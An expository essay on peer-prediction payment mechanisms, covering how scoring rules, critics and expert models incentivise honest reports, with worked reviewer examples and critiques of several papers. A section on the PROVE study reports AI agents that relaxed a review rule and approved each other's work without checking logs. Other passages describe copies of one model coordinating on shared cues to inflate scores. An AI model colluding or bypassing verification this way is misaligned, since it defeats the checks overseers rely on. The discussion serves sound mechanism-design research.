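Qiu and colleagues divide the work differently, adapting a mechanism from *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023). That paper illustrates the mechanism with three friends watching a political debate. Two of them, the source and the target, each say who won. The third, the expert, forecasts the target's opinion twice, before and after hearing the source's.

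The source earns the improvement in the expert's forecast, measured with the logarithmic score. If the expert gave the target's actual answer a probability of 50% beforehand and 80% afterwards, the source earns ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or about 0.47. The expert earns the sum of the two logarithms. Because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, the expert does best by stating what it believes both times.

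With an expert, the principal doesn't have to know how the signals are related or estimate this from many similar tasks, as other mechanisms require, so a single question is enough. Schoenebeck and Yu also point out that a reviewer who likes a paper on an unpopular topic may expect a rule learned from all papers to mispredict her rating, while an expert who has seen the paper can allow for the topic.

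In Qiu and colleagues' version, every participating model answers the question once. Its answer is the source in some rounds and the target in others, while separate expert models make the forecasts. Participants earn nothing when their answer is the target, but they can't tell beforehand which role it will play. The table shows how one expert's forecasts would work in the reviewers' example, where one reviewer is the source and her colleague is the target.

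| What the expert does | Average score of the source | Average pay of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| States 50% for each answer, then 80% for the answer that the source gave | 0.19 | −1.19 |
| Ignores the source and states 50% both times | 0 | −1.39 |
| Overreacts and gives 99% to the source's answer | −0.24 | −1.62 |
| States 99% for "high" at first, then 80% for the source's answer | 1.81 | −2.81 |

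The last row shows why the expert can't have the same contract as Robertson and Koyejo's overseer. A bad first forecast makes the improvement look enormous, so an expert who earned the sum of the agents' scores would give a bad first forecast every time and could inflate the scores without limit. Tying the scorer's pay to the agents' scores is safe only when the scorer's choices can lower the scores but not inflate them. This is true of a critic that judges randomly drawn pairs one at a time, but not of an expert who chooses its own starting forecast.

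Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty by all participants and experts is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium when everyone shares the same prior probabilities. Their theorem also states that this equilibrium pays at least as much as any other "for any agent", but the proof covers only the participants, and the statement is false for the experts. If every participant always writes "high", an expert can forecast this with certainty and earns 0, compared with −1.19 when the participants are honest. The expert has no reason to misstate its forecasts, but it would gain if the participants gave uninformative reports like these.

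Schoenebeck and Yu's original mechanism handles this better. According to Qiu and colleagues, it has a coefficient of 3 on the second term of the source's payment, the one for the first forecast. They dropped this coefficient to get a steadier evaluation score. The source's incentives are the same either way, since her answer doesn't affect the first forecast. But with the coefficient, the payments to the source and expert add up to twice the mutual information, so the group earns less when answers are dull. If the three friends also take turns in all three roles, as Schoenebeck and Yu suggest, each shares the loss. Qiu and colleagues' experts never take a turn as participants.

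None of this has been tested in practice. Qiu and colleagues say in their introduction that the experts need not be inherently honest, and the theorem supports this for experts who receive the reward. But no expert receives it in their experiments. They write in the caption to their diagram of the method that experts "are assumed to be honest", and explain in an appendix that they did not use the expert scores because weak models make good experts and seem less inclined to deceive. The software also makes the expert model produce the target's exact answer and reads off the probability the model assigned to it, rather than asking the expert to state the odds. Their results therefore concern the participants' incentives, since the experts are used only for measurement.

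### Four editors

Neither paper analyzes what a principal with other interests would do. The analysis of the four editors below applies the two payment rules to the running example and is not from the literature.

Suppose first that the editor earns the sum of the reviewers' scores, as Robertson and Koyejo propose. If he has to choose a critic before he sees the reports, he wants the most accurate one he can find. If he may choose afterwards, he can fit the critic to the sample. For example, suppose both reviewers report coin tosses, and the editor sees one real pair of reports and one shuffled pair. The two pairs differ three times out of four. When they do, he can choose a critic that labels the real pair "same source" and the other "shuffled", which scores 1. He therefore averages 0.75 on reports that contain no information. With free text, two pairs are almost never identical, so he would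 score 1 almost every time. The publisher can prevent this by making him commit to a critic in advance, or by using half of the papers to choose the critic and the other half to score it, as Shnayder and colleagues do for Correlated Agreement.

Even an editor who commits in advance cares only about the total score, and this can hurt individual reviewers. Suppose any two of three reviewers have signals related as in the running example, but one reviewer reads the scale upside down. Under the rule "same source if the reports match", the two ordinary reviewers score 0.30 with each other, but each scores −0.30 with the third. The opposite rule, "same source if the reports differ", flips these signs and makes the total positive, so the editor chooses it. The confused reviewer then earns 0.60 and the other two earn nothing. A separate rule for each pair would solve the problem, but Robertson and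 Koyejo use one critic for all pairs and acknowledge that they assume a fixed strategy will work across them. This assumption is reasonable where everyone uses words in their ordinary sense.

An editor who pays the reviewers out of his own budget has the opposite interest. He already has the reports, so he loses nothing by underpaying for them. Reviewers might complain about the rule that charges honest ones 0.30, but he could instead label every pair "same source" and pay them zero, which would look like the work of a lenient or clumsy critic. As the expert in the other design, he could get the same result by ignoring what the source said. More generally, if he receives a share a of the total score and bears a share b of the cost, his payoff is (a − b) times the total. He wants an accurate critic when a is larger than b, wants a useless one when b is larger, and has no preference when they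 are equal. Robertson and Koyejo's claim about the overseer therefore holds only if someone else provides most of the money.

A principal's wish to save money becomes a problem when he can act on it after reading the reports. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) starts from a principal who minimises the agents' expected reward, subject to constraints such as truthfulness. This is harmless because he sets the payment rule before anyone has reported. If the publisher doesn't want to fund the payments, she can require the editor to publish his critic beforehand and let an outsider rerun it on the same pairs. Dividing a fixed pot among the reviewers in proportion to their scores would also remove the editor's interest in low totals, though he could still influence who gets the larger share.

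An editor who favours one of the reviewers may want to distort the scoring. Under TVD-MI he can't raise her expected score above the ceiling, because the bound holds for each of her pairs, but he can lower her rivals' scores. With three honest reviewers, each pair scores 0.30, so each reviewer earns 0.60 and the editor earns 1.80. If he labels everything "same source" when he compares the two rivals, they drop to 0.30 each while his favourite keeps her 0.60, and his own pay falls to 1.20. He loses two points for every point of lead he gives her, because both rivals' scores fall by that amount. That loss is a real deterrent if the scores only determine bonuses, but a weak one if they decide which company's model wins a contract.

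The remedy is to use the same critic for all pairs and hide the reviewers' names. This works less well if the critic can recognise who wrote a report from its style. Robertson and Koyejo mention that language models can be biased as evaluators, especially of models that share their architecture or training data. In the experts' design, favouritism can raise scores as well as lower them. An expert who distorts its first forecast loses exactly as many points as the source gains, so an expert with a large enough outside interest would accept the loss. Using several independent experts would reduce the effect, but someone still has to pick them. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing various models on a small set of tasks with known answers and choosing the best performer. This guards against favouritism only if the choice is final before the contested models have been scored.

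The fourth editor, like the first, earns the sum of the scores, but he selects the shuffled pairs after reading the reports and uses only those in which the answers differ. The rule "same source if the reports match" then never makes a mistake on a shuffled pair, and honest reviewers score 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8. Reviewers who toss coins match on half of the real pairs and score 0.5, which is more than honest reviewers earn under fair scoring. Reviewers who always write "high" still earn nothing, because he can't find a shuffled pair that differs. The ceiling disappears because the selected pairs don't have the probabilities P(x)P(y) that independent reports would have, so step 2 of the proof no longer applies.

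A payment meant to stop the principal from lowering the scores gives him a reason to inflate them. The critic bound doesn't prevent this if he controls the comparison, so the publisher has to draw the shuffled pairs at random herself or, if there are few papers, use every possible combination.

She also has to decide which papers to draw from. Suppose half of the submissions are about mathematics and half about history, and two reviewers read only the titles. A critic that judges by subject will recognise all their real pairs. The reviewers then score 1 if the shuffled pairs always cross the two fields, 0.5 if the pairs are drawn at random from the whole pool, and 0 if both reports in a shuffled pair always come from the same field. This is a practical risk because Robertson and Koyejo prompt the critic to consider "similar topics or themes". An editor who can define the pool can therefore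 inflate everyone's score without changing any reports. The experts' design has no shuffled pairs, but it gives the principal a similar choice. Qiu and colleagues show the expert a few earlier questions with both participants' answers, so that it can learn how the target tends to answer. They pick these examples at random, but a principal who picked them by hand could make some participants easier to predict than others.

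All these safeguards apply after the agents have made their observations. An editor could raise the scores before then by attaching his own verdict to every paper he sends out. If both reviewers copy it, and he likes half of the papers, their reports always match on the same paper and match half the time on different ones. They therefore score 0.5, the maximum with two answers, and an audit of the critic or the shuffling would find nothing wrong. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) studies a related case, in which the party being observed manipulates what the observers see, and notes that the peer-prediction literature had not considered this. Its example is a small business owner who tries to influence her neighbours' opinion of her before they assess her through peer prediction.

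## Checking for coordinated answers and shared cues

The editor who attached his verdict to every paper raised the reviewers' scores by giving them something to copy, but reviewers can also find something to copy on their own. The results on distorted answers cover a reviewer who uses only her own signal and private randomness. In practice, she may also have noticed the paper's length, seen her colleague's earlier reports, or asked the same chatbot he uses. Any of these can let the two of them earn more than honest reviewers.

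### A coin that both reviewers can see

Suppose half of the papers are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. If both reviewers ignore quality and report "high" on long papers and "low" on short ones, their reports always match and each answer comes up half the time. Their TVD-MI is 0.50, the maximum for two answers, compared with 0.30 for honest reviewers. Coordinating this way also raises Shannon mutual information from 0.19 to 0.69 and the average payment in Kong's four-paper mechanism from 0.09 to 0.25.

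The proof of the data processing inequality fails at its first step here, because the length links the two reports as well as the reviewers' signals. Counting the length as part of each reviewer's signal would repair the proof, but the inequality would then favour reporting everything that both reviewers know, whether or not the editor wants it. The table shows what a reviewer earns. Reporting both quality and length requires a form that allows both, such as free text.

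| Reviewer reports | Colleague reports quality | Colleague reports length | Colleague reports both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (honest) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Length | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Honesty is still an equilibrium, because length does not predict an honest colleague's report. But it is no longer dominant, because an honest reviewer earns nothing if her colleague reports length. It also has a lower expected reward than the equilibrium in which both reviewers report length. If a reviewer thinks her colleague reports length with probability p, she expects 0.30 × (1 − p) from honesty and 0.50 × p from reporting length, so she gains by switching to length once p exceeds 37.5%.

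Coordination is risky on a form with two boxes, because reviewers who can't talk to each other may pick different features, such as the paper's length and its number of authors, and both earn nothing. Free text removes this risk. If the critic is the best possible one, a reviewer never loses by adding a remark about length to an honest review, since each entry in the bottom row is at least as high as the others in its column. If her colleague adds the same remark, both gain.

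### Copies of one model, and people with the same chatbot

An equilibrium rules out only gains from deviating alone, so it offers little assurance when the two agents are copies of one language model working from the same prompt. Whatever leads one copy to judge by length will probably lead the other to do so too, even if they exchange no messages. The relevant comparison is then between 0.50 and 0.30, and the zero for a lone deviation hardly matters. The copies may both judge by length because they share the same tendencies, even if neither is trying to raise its score.

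People who use the same chatbot are in a similar position. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study reporting that up to 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had used language models to cheat when summarising texts. They call the chatbot's answer a "cheap signal" because it takes almost no effort to get and depends strongly on other workers' cheap signals.

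A chatbot's answer is usually related to quality, so it is more tempting to copy than the coin. Suppose each reviewer judges a paper correctly 89% of the time and errs independently, which roughly produces the probabilities in the running example. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who copies it while her colleague stays honest scores about 0.35, more than the 0.30 she would get for her own opinion, so honesty is not even an equilibrium. Something similar can happen with real data. When Zhang and colleagues compared ratings of chatbot answers, GPT-4's labels shared more information with a human's labels than two human experts' labels shared with each other.

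### Scoring what remains once the cue is known

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how strongly two agents' reports depend on each other among questions with the same cue. They assume the principal can observe something close to that cue. For example, if he suspects that workers are using a chatbot, he can ask a chatbot the same questions. Their mechanism is Correlated Agreement with one change. The principal gets a chatbot's answer to each question, or to a sample of them, groups the questions by that answer, and picks the bonus question and the penalty question from the same group. He averages the results over many such picks, weighting each group by its share of the questions.

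With honest agents, the expected score is the conditional TVD-MI, which is the ordinary TVD-MI computed within each group and then averaged. If the editor groups the papers by length, reviewers who report length both write "high" on every long paper. They agree as often on two different long papers as on the same one, so they earn 0, and the same is true for short papers. Honest reviewers agree no more often on two papers of the same length than on any other two, so they still earn 0.30. The score for free-text reviewers who mention both quality and length drops from 0.55 to 0.30.

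The editor lost nothing in this example because length was irrelevant to quality. If he instead groups the papers by the answers of a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who submits exactly those answers earns 0, but honest reviewers earn only about 0.06. Most of what they know about the papers is already in the chatbot's answers, and the score rewards only what they add. If the chatbot were perfect, honest reviewers would also earn 0. Zhang and colleagues intend the method for subjective questions, or for tasks where human experts set the standard. They warn that if language models became much better than people at a task, the remaining agreement between human answers might no longer reflect the truth, and the method could reward shared errors.

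### The two assumptions

The reviewer in this example copied exactly the answers that the editor had. If the chatbot's mistakes vary independently from one run to the next, a reviewer who generates a fresh set of answers can earn about 0.07 against an honest colleague, slightly more than the 0.06 for honesty. The main theorem in Zhang and colleagues rules this out with two assumptions:

- once the principal's chatbot answer is known, an agent's cheap signal says almost nothing more about the truth;
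- once the truth and the principal's chatbot answer are known, two agents' cheap signals are almost independent of each other.

If both hold, and the principal knows which answers tend to go together, no combination of strategies beats universal honesty by more than (e + a + b) × n² + (a + b) × n³. Here n is the number of possible answers, a and b are the errors in the first assumption for the two agents, and e is the error in the second. If every error is 0.01, this limit is 0.28 with two answers, almost as much as the honest reviewers earn. On a five-point scale it is 3.25, which is more than any possible score, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the errors are much smaller.

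The assumptions have to be this strict because agents may mix the cue with their honest opinion. Suppose one paper in ten has an appendix, which has nothing to do with quality, and the editor's chatbot answers don't reflect it. Reviewers who report only whether there is an appendix earn 0.18, less than honest ones. But if they write "high" on every paper with an appendix and are honest about the rest, they earn 0.315. This is also an equilibrium. (The example that Zhang and colleagues give for the same point breaks a condition of their own model, in which an agent's considered opinion and her cheap signal are independent once the truth is known. The appendix example meets that condition and leads to the same conclusion.)

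Zhang and colleagues consider such mixing unrealistic, because the agent has to do the work first and then spoil the result. They therefore also study "naive strategies", in which an agent is honest on some questions and copies the chatbot or answers at random on the rest. A weaker assumption is enough for these strategies. Conditional on the principal's chatbot answers, two honest people must share more information with each other than two chatbot users do, and more than a chatbot user shares with an honest person. The claim that agents would rarely mix is plausible for human workers, but less so for an AI system in training, which may settle on any strategy that scores well.

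### Tests of conditional scoring

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumptions on two datasets. In one, workers had labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, people had used a five-point scale to compare pairs of chatbot answers to 10,461 prompts. The researchers had five language models answer every question three times. Two of the answers represented those of cheating workers, and the third represented the principal's sample. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open-weight models, all now several generations old.

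The two strict assumptions generally failed. Conditioning on another answer from the same model weakened the link between a model's answers and a person's but did not remove it. The size of the problem depends on the task. The researchers write that the remaining dependence between two models always exceeded 0.05, the level they give for random answers, but 20 of their 25 values for the hatefulness labels are below 0.05.

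The weaker assumption fared better. Two people shared more information than two language models in 99 of 100 combinations of models and labelling tasks, as long as the principal used the same model as one of the cheaters. The exception was on the preference data, when both cheaters and the principal used GPT-4. After conditioning, the two cheaters had a TVD-MI of 0.128, against 0.113 for two people. (These figures are half the paper's because its formula omits the factor of one half.) The one failure involved copies of the strongest model tested, the case that matters most for a principal whose agents all run on one model.

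The researchers then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Some copied a language model, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater when the copiers used GPT-4. A value of 0.5 would be no better than guessing. One trial in ten fell below the figure in each "low end" column.

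| Task | Correlated Agreement, average | Low end | Conditional version, average | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Offensiveness | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Toxicity | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Preferences | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The improvement is large only for preferences, where two GPT-4 cheaters also shared more information than two people did. Both can be true because at most a fifth of the workers copied GPT-4, so the mechanism usually compared a copier with someone who hadn't. Copiers scored lower in those comparisons than another person would have. If everyone copied GPT-4, however, the average score would be higher than if everyone was honest. Conditional scoring can therefore catch a minority of copiers and still fail to make honesty the best-paid option for the group.

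On preference data with GPT-3.5 cheaters, a standard statistical method that estimates each worker's error rates outperformed the conditional mechanism, scoring 0.96 against 0.91. That method works well when cheaters are few or use different models, because they then look like outliers. The conditional mechanism performed more steadily when the researchers varied the mix of cheaters. A principal who doesn't know which chatbot the workers use can compute the score once for each likely model and keep the lowest result. In most tests, the mechanism beat ordinary Correlated Agreement even with chatbot answers to only half of the questions.

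Zhang and colleagues also tried a version for written reviews, using 500 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 scores for qualities such as novelty and clarity, and the researchers removed whatever the scores had in common with a chatbot's review of the same paper before comparing two reviewers. This method separated reviewers from cheaters better than a direct comparison did, but the theorems don't cover it. The researchers think the principal may have to verify a substantial number of answers himself if agents mix cues with real opinions.

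### What people did on Mechanical Turk

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues used workers on Mechanical Turk to test whether agents find a better-paid equilibrium. The workers played children collecting sweets on Halloween. A group visits one of two houses, each equally likely. One house gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise give gummy bears. Each child privately receives one sweet and then tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, so he pays each child according to what that child and the others claim.

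Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together. They couldn't send messages but saw a summary of the claims from earlier rounds. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to the average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. After excluding games in which someone lost their connection, the researchers had 413 group games under four payment rules. Everyone reporting honestly was an equilibrium under all four rules.

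| Payment rule | Reward if all are honest | Reward if all give the same answer | Games that ended in a fixed-answer equilibrium | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer pays best | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% on the best-paid answer | About 5% |
| Both answers pay alike | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| Identical answers are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5%, with one player answering differently | None |
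| Identical answers pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

Under the second rule, a small cue was enough for players to coordinate. Neither answer paid more, but players wrote afterwards that they had settled on gummy bears because these were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets. The last two rules largely prevented such coordination but did not make players honest. Under the third, more than half of the players used a strategy close to answering at random, perhaps because they could not work out the payment rule.

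In a fifth condition, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, although their pay did not depend on it. Only 15% to 20% did so under the first, third and fourth payment rules. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour.

Kong and colleagues reply that the task took almost no effort, because players only had to repeat what was on the screen. They add that the researchers told players the payments but not that everyone being honest was an equilibrium, which a real surveyor would have good reason to explain. The first point is stronger, because a flat fee works when telling the truth takes no effort but gives a reviewer no reason to read the paper. It is unclear whether an explanation would have helped, since under the first two rules players would have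 had good reason to ignore it.

Another weakness of the comparison with flat pay is that those players had no partners and saw no one else's claims, so the payment rule was not the only difference. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the same groups together for many rounds creates a repeated game, which can have equilibria of its own, and they suggest drawing new partners each round. They also tested an older mechanism rather than a score based on mutual information, which gives nothing for the constant answer. The experiment is still relevant to the coin because it shows that strangers who can't talk to each other may find a profitable convention within 20 rounds if they see one another's past reports.

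Other human evidence is more favourable. Lehmann describes a randomised trial from 2021 with 1,284 participants. People paid for matching the predictions of proven forecasters were significantly more accurate than people who were just asked for their views. The participants had no contact with the forecasters, so they had little chance to agree with them on an arbitrary cue. But they may have seen the forecasters' predictions as a good stand-in for the truth, which makes the trial a weaker test of peer prediction between equals. After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann finds the evidence that they increase truth-telling limited and generally weak, partly because most are too complex for participants to understand.

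### AI agents that approve each other's work

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that learned to approve each other's work without checking it, in a game designed by Shi and colleagues. Two agents each complete a task and then judge whether the other's answer is correct, over ten episodes that both remember. The rules allow an agent to accept the other's work only after receiving the complete work log, but the log is too long for the message limit, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject.

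At first, agents rejected work that came without the log. But the work was usually correct, so they received feedback that their rejections were wrong. Many then wrote notes to themselves that relaxed the rule, and began to accept work without the log. Luo and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues found this in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

Luo and colleagues call this collusion, but unlike in peer prediction, an agent in this game earns points when its verdict matches whether the other's work was correct, not when it matches another agent's report. If the work is correct 87% of the time, as it was for the model that Luo and colleagues trained, accepting it unread earns an average of 8.7 points out of 10 and rejecting it unread earns 1.3. Each agent therefore does best by accepting, regardless of what the other does, so the agents have no need to coordinate. A score based on mutual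 information would give no points for accepting everything or for rejecting everything, so it would not reward the agents for following the rule either.

In the game, as in the Mechanical Turk experiment, the behaviour developed through repeated feedback. No agent needed to be told to cheat, and with the model that Luo and colleagues examined, none accepted without the log in the first episode. A single-round test could miss such behaviour entirely. To train it away, Luo and colleagues rewarded verdicts according to whether the log had arrived, and the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%. This worked because a simple program could compare the messages with the original log. A principal who needs peer prediction usually has no such record of how an agent reached its answer.

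## Calculating what an agent can still gain

An agent that shares no cue with its peers may still gain by distorting its answer, because it may want more than a high score and because the principal has to estimate probabilities that the theorems take as known. Anyone who claims that little gain remains therefore has to quantify it. Theorists usually do so through approximate incentive compatibility, a guarantee that no deviation gains an agent more than a stated amount, epsilon. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to Bayes–Nash equilibria, so that no agent gains more than epsilon by deviating alone.

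Whether an epsilon is large or small depends on the scale of the score. An epsilon of 0.1 is a third of what an honest reviewer earns under TVD-MI in the running example, but it is trivial for a score that can reach 20 points. An epsilon bound also limits the gain from lying without eliminating it. A person may not bother to lie for a tiny gain, but a model trained on its score may well learn any distortion that consistently raises that score.

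### Outside interests

A reviewer who can't raise her TVD-MI score by distorting her signal may have other reasons to distort it, such as wanting the journal to accept a friend's paper. Lu and colleagues' utility function doesn't cover this case because it includes only payment and the cost of effort, but the running example is enough to show how large the problem is.

If a reviewer reports a share q of her "low" signals as "high" while her colleague is honest, every excess shrinks by the factor 1 − q. Her score drops from 0.30 to 0.30(1 − q), a loss of 0.30q. Suppose the editor pays alpha dollars per point on each paper, and reporting every "low" as "high" would be worth B dollars per paper to the reviewer. Distorting a share q then brings her Bq dollars and costs her 0.30q × alpha. Both amounts are proportional to q, so she distorts every "low" signal if B is more than 0.30 × alpha and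 none if it is less. To deter her, the editor must set alpha above B/0.30.

Most outside interests concern only a few papers, though, and small distortions cost little. Suppose she reviews 100 papers, finds about 50 "low", and cares only about her friend's. Changing that one report is a distortion of q = 0.02, which lowers her average score by 0.006, or 0.60 points over 100 papers. At a dollar per point, she gives up 60 cents out of $30. If the favour is worth $100 to her, the editor must pay about $167 per point to deter it, and 100 honest reviews then cost him $5,000. He can't save money by raising the rate for that one paper unless he knows which paper it is.

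The penalty also depends on the score. A reviewer who lies about one paper in 100 loses 2% of the honest total under TVD-MI but about 4% under Shannon's measure or the determinant-based mechanism, so under either of those two the same budget deters a favour roughly twice as large. Some distortions carry no penalty under TVD-MI. On the form with three grades, reporting "excellent" as "good" left the score unchanged, so an outside interest worth one cent would be enough to tip the reviewer, however much she was paid.

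If her colleague also independently turns a share r of his "low" signals into "high", her score is 0.30(1 − q)(1 − r), so her distortions lower it by only 0.30q(1 − r). Suppose both reviewers would like the journal to publish more papers, and the editor has set the rate 50% above the minimum. Neither gains by lying while the other is honest, but if one distorts more than a third of their "low" signals, the other does best to distort all of theirs.

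### Errors in the forecasts

A higher payment rate deters lying more strongly only if the score is accurate. When a language model supplies the probabilities, its errors can make a lie profitable, and a higher rate multiplies that profit too.

Lu and colleagues replace the shared probabilities in Miller and colleagues' original mechanism with a language model. The model reads one review, and the reviewer earns the logarithm of the probability the model then gives to her colleague's review. They assume that, whatever signal a careful reviewer receives, the forecast based on it scores on average at most epsilon points below the true probabilities. (As before, this loss is the sum of p × ln(p/q), where p is the true probability and q is the forecast.) The agents must also know that the model is this accurate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong. If the colleague is honest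 and careful, the bound follows in three steps.

1. An honest report leads to a forecast that scores at most epsilon less than the truth would.
2. A dishonest report leads to some other forecast. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, that forecast can't score more on average than the truth would.
3. Lying therefore gains at most epsilon.

The dissatisfied buyer can gain by lying if the model's forecast after a complaint is wrong. Suppose the model gives the next buyer a 30% chance of being satisfied after her complaint, instead of the correct 54%, but correctly forecasts 71% after praise. Her expected score is then about −0.81 if she is honest and −0.75 if she gives false praise. She gains 0.06 by lying, which is within the bound because the model's forecast after a complaint scores 0.12 lower in expectation than the correct forecast.

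The editor must also pay enough to make careful reading worthwhile. Lu and colleagues set the pay rate, alpha, to the larger of two ratios. The first is the cost of careful reading divided by the information that a careful review shares with the colleague's review. The second is the extra cost of reading carefully instead of skimming, divided by the shared information that a skimmer misses. At this rate, no deviation gains more than alpha × epsilon dollars.

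Suppose reading a paper costs a reviewer $10 in effort, skimming is impossible, and the reviewers' signals share 0.19 points of Shannon information. The rate is then about $53 per point, and an epsilon of 0.05 leaves a possible gain of about $2.60 per paper. If a reviewer can instead skim for $2, saving $8 and missing only 0.02 points, the rate rises to $400 per point and the possible gain to $20. That is twice the cost of reading the paper, so the guarantee is worthless even though the model is just as accurate. Lu and colleagues' second mechanism shows the model the paper's abstract first, which removes the reward for repeating it. But this can leave less information to reward, which raises the rate further.

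Model error also weakens the deterrent against outside interests. With exact forecasts, a reviewer who saw "low" and says "high" loses 0.83 points. If each forecast can be off by 0.05, she may lose as little as 0.39, so the editor would have to double the rate to deter the same favour.

In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) prove a similar bound for ranking candidates. Their score estimates Shannon information by measuring how much a candidate's review improves a language model's forecast of a reference review. Suppose someone could produce candidate L's reviews by adding noise to candidate H's, without looking at the papers. Then, given unlimited papers and a forecast error below epsilon, L's score exceeds H's by at most epsilon.

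Their proposition, as printed, measures the forecast error in the wrong direction, with the model's probabilities where p should be. A model could satisfy that condition with an epsilon of just over 0.01 and still give zero probability to something that reference reviewers write 1% of the time. Its logarithmic score would be minus infinity whenever a reviewer wrote it. The proof uses the correct direction, which rules this out.

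Their published results give some idea of how large the errors are. Xu and colleagues scored 20 language models on their reviews of conference papers, using first Llama 3.1 70B and then the smaller 8B version as the forecaster. Every score was 26 to 36 points higher with the smaller forecaster. Much of this shift is common to all the candidates and doesn't affect the ranking, but Claude 2's lead over Gemini Pro grew from 5.3 points to 15.3. If both forecasters were within epsilon of the truth, the two leads could differ by at most twice epsilon, so at least one forecaster must be off by about 5 points, leaving sampling error aside. With the larger forecaster, 16 of the 20 candidates scored within 4.1 points of each other, so a bound with an epsilon of 5 could not settle the order of any two of them. In practice the rankings were much more stable than this, with a rank correlation of 0.93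 between the two forecasters, and the evidence for the ranking is this stability rather than the bound.

### Participants and experts who disagree

In Qiu and colleagues' design, the forecasts come from expert models. An honest participant can lose points if the experts' beliefs differ from hers, just as she can if a model makes errors. Their first theorem assumes shared prior probabilities, which Qiu and colleagues consider unrealistic and the main obstacle to using the method. Their Theorem 2 instead assumes a large and varied pool of agents. A participant who knows that one expert has an odd belief can tailor her answer to it, but this gains her little when that expert is one of thousands.

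The theorem assumes that the participants' and experts' priors are independent draws from the same population, and that two constants are finite:

- I0 is the most that learning one participant's answer can change the log probability of another's, under any one prior.
- L0 is the most that two agents' log probabilities for the same answer can differ.

With probability at least 1 − delta, universal honesty is then an equilibrium up to epsilon if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

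(16(I0 + L0) / epsilon) × ln( (I0 + L0)/epsilon + |A|/delta ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. In a multiple-choice question with four options, suppose nobody ever gives any option a probability below 1%. Each constant is then at most ln 97, or about 4.6, so 10 is a reasonable allowance for their sum. With epsilon at 0.1 and delta at 0.05, the formula requires about 8,300 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,023 ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits and common symbols), it requires about 8 million of each.

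These numbers may be too low. The formula grows with 1/epsilon, but the proof refers to a term in it that grows with 1/epsilon². The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, the standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, which would normally lead to the square. With the square in both places, the requirement is about 110,000 for four options and 80 million for text.

An allowance of 10 is also optimistic for long answers. I0 must be at least the average information between two answers, and Xu and colleagues' estimates of that average for conference reviews are nearly all above 15. With a sum of 20 and a looser epsilon of one point, the original formula still requires about 1.6 million of each.

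Qiu and colleagues' experiments use two to six participants and usually one expert. They found that larger pools resisted deception better, which they say validates Theorem 2. The trend fits the idea behind the theorem, but the theorem guarantees nothing for pools this small. Its condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so small pools may still work well, but only experiments can establish why. In the training experiment, all four participants began as copies of one model, so adding more copies would not have added priors. The theorem also assumes a variant of the scoring that averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm, whereas the main algorithm averages the logarithms. Qiu and colleagues consider this difference minor.

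A large pool doesn't help a participant who already knows that her beliefs are unusual. The proof first assumes that every participant holds the population's average belief, then treats departures from it as noise. That is reasonable only if she chooses her strategy before she knows what she will believe.

Suppose a reviewer thinks her taste is the opposite of everyone else's, so when she sees "low" she expects a colleague to say "high" with probability 0.8. One expert in ten agrees with her, and the others treat her as an ordinary reviewer. After she reports "low", the experts' average forecast of "high" is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. She expects the forecast to score −1.14 if she is honest and −0.51 if she says "high". Adding more experts from the same population would not change this.

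### Too few reports

A principal who doesn't know the distribution of reports has to estimate from a sample how much information the reports share. Robertson and Koyejo's mechanism pays agents according to certified scores, which are lower bounds on this shared information at a stated confidence level. Their Theorem 3.3 limits how high such a bound can be if it must hold for every possible distribution and depends only on which reports recur in the sample, not on their content.

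Suppose the principal has N pairs of reports and wants a lower bound with confidence 1 − delta. For any whole number k, let M = 2kN². With probability at least 1 − delta − 1/k, his bound is no higher than

(1/M) × f(M) + (1 − 1/M) × f(0).

For Shannon's measure this ceiling is ln M, and for TVD-MI it is 1 − 1/M. With N = 100 and k = 20, M is 400,000, so the ceiling is about 12.9 nats for Shannon's measure (a nat is one point when the logarithm is natural) and 0.9999975 for TVD-MI.

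An example with two reviewers who always write identical reviews, chosen from a list of equally likely texts, shows where the ceiling comes from. Their Shannon information is the logarithm of the number of texts on the list, which is 12.9 nats for 400,000 texts and 27.6 nats for a trillion. In a sample of 100 papers, the principal will almost certainly see 100 different reviews in both cases, so he can't safely certify more than 12.9 nats. The proof applies the same idea to any distribution.

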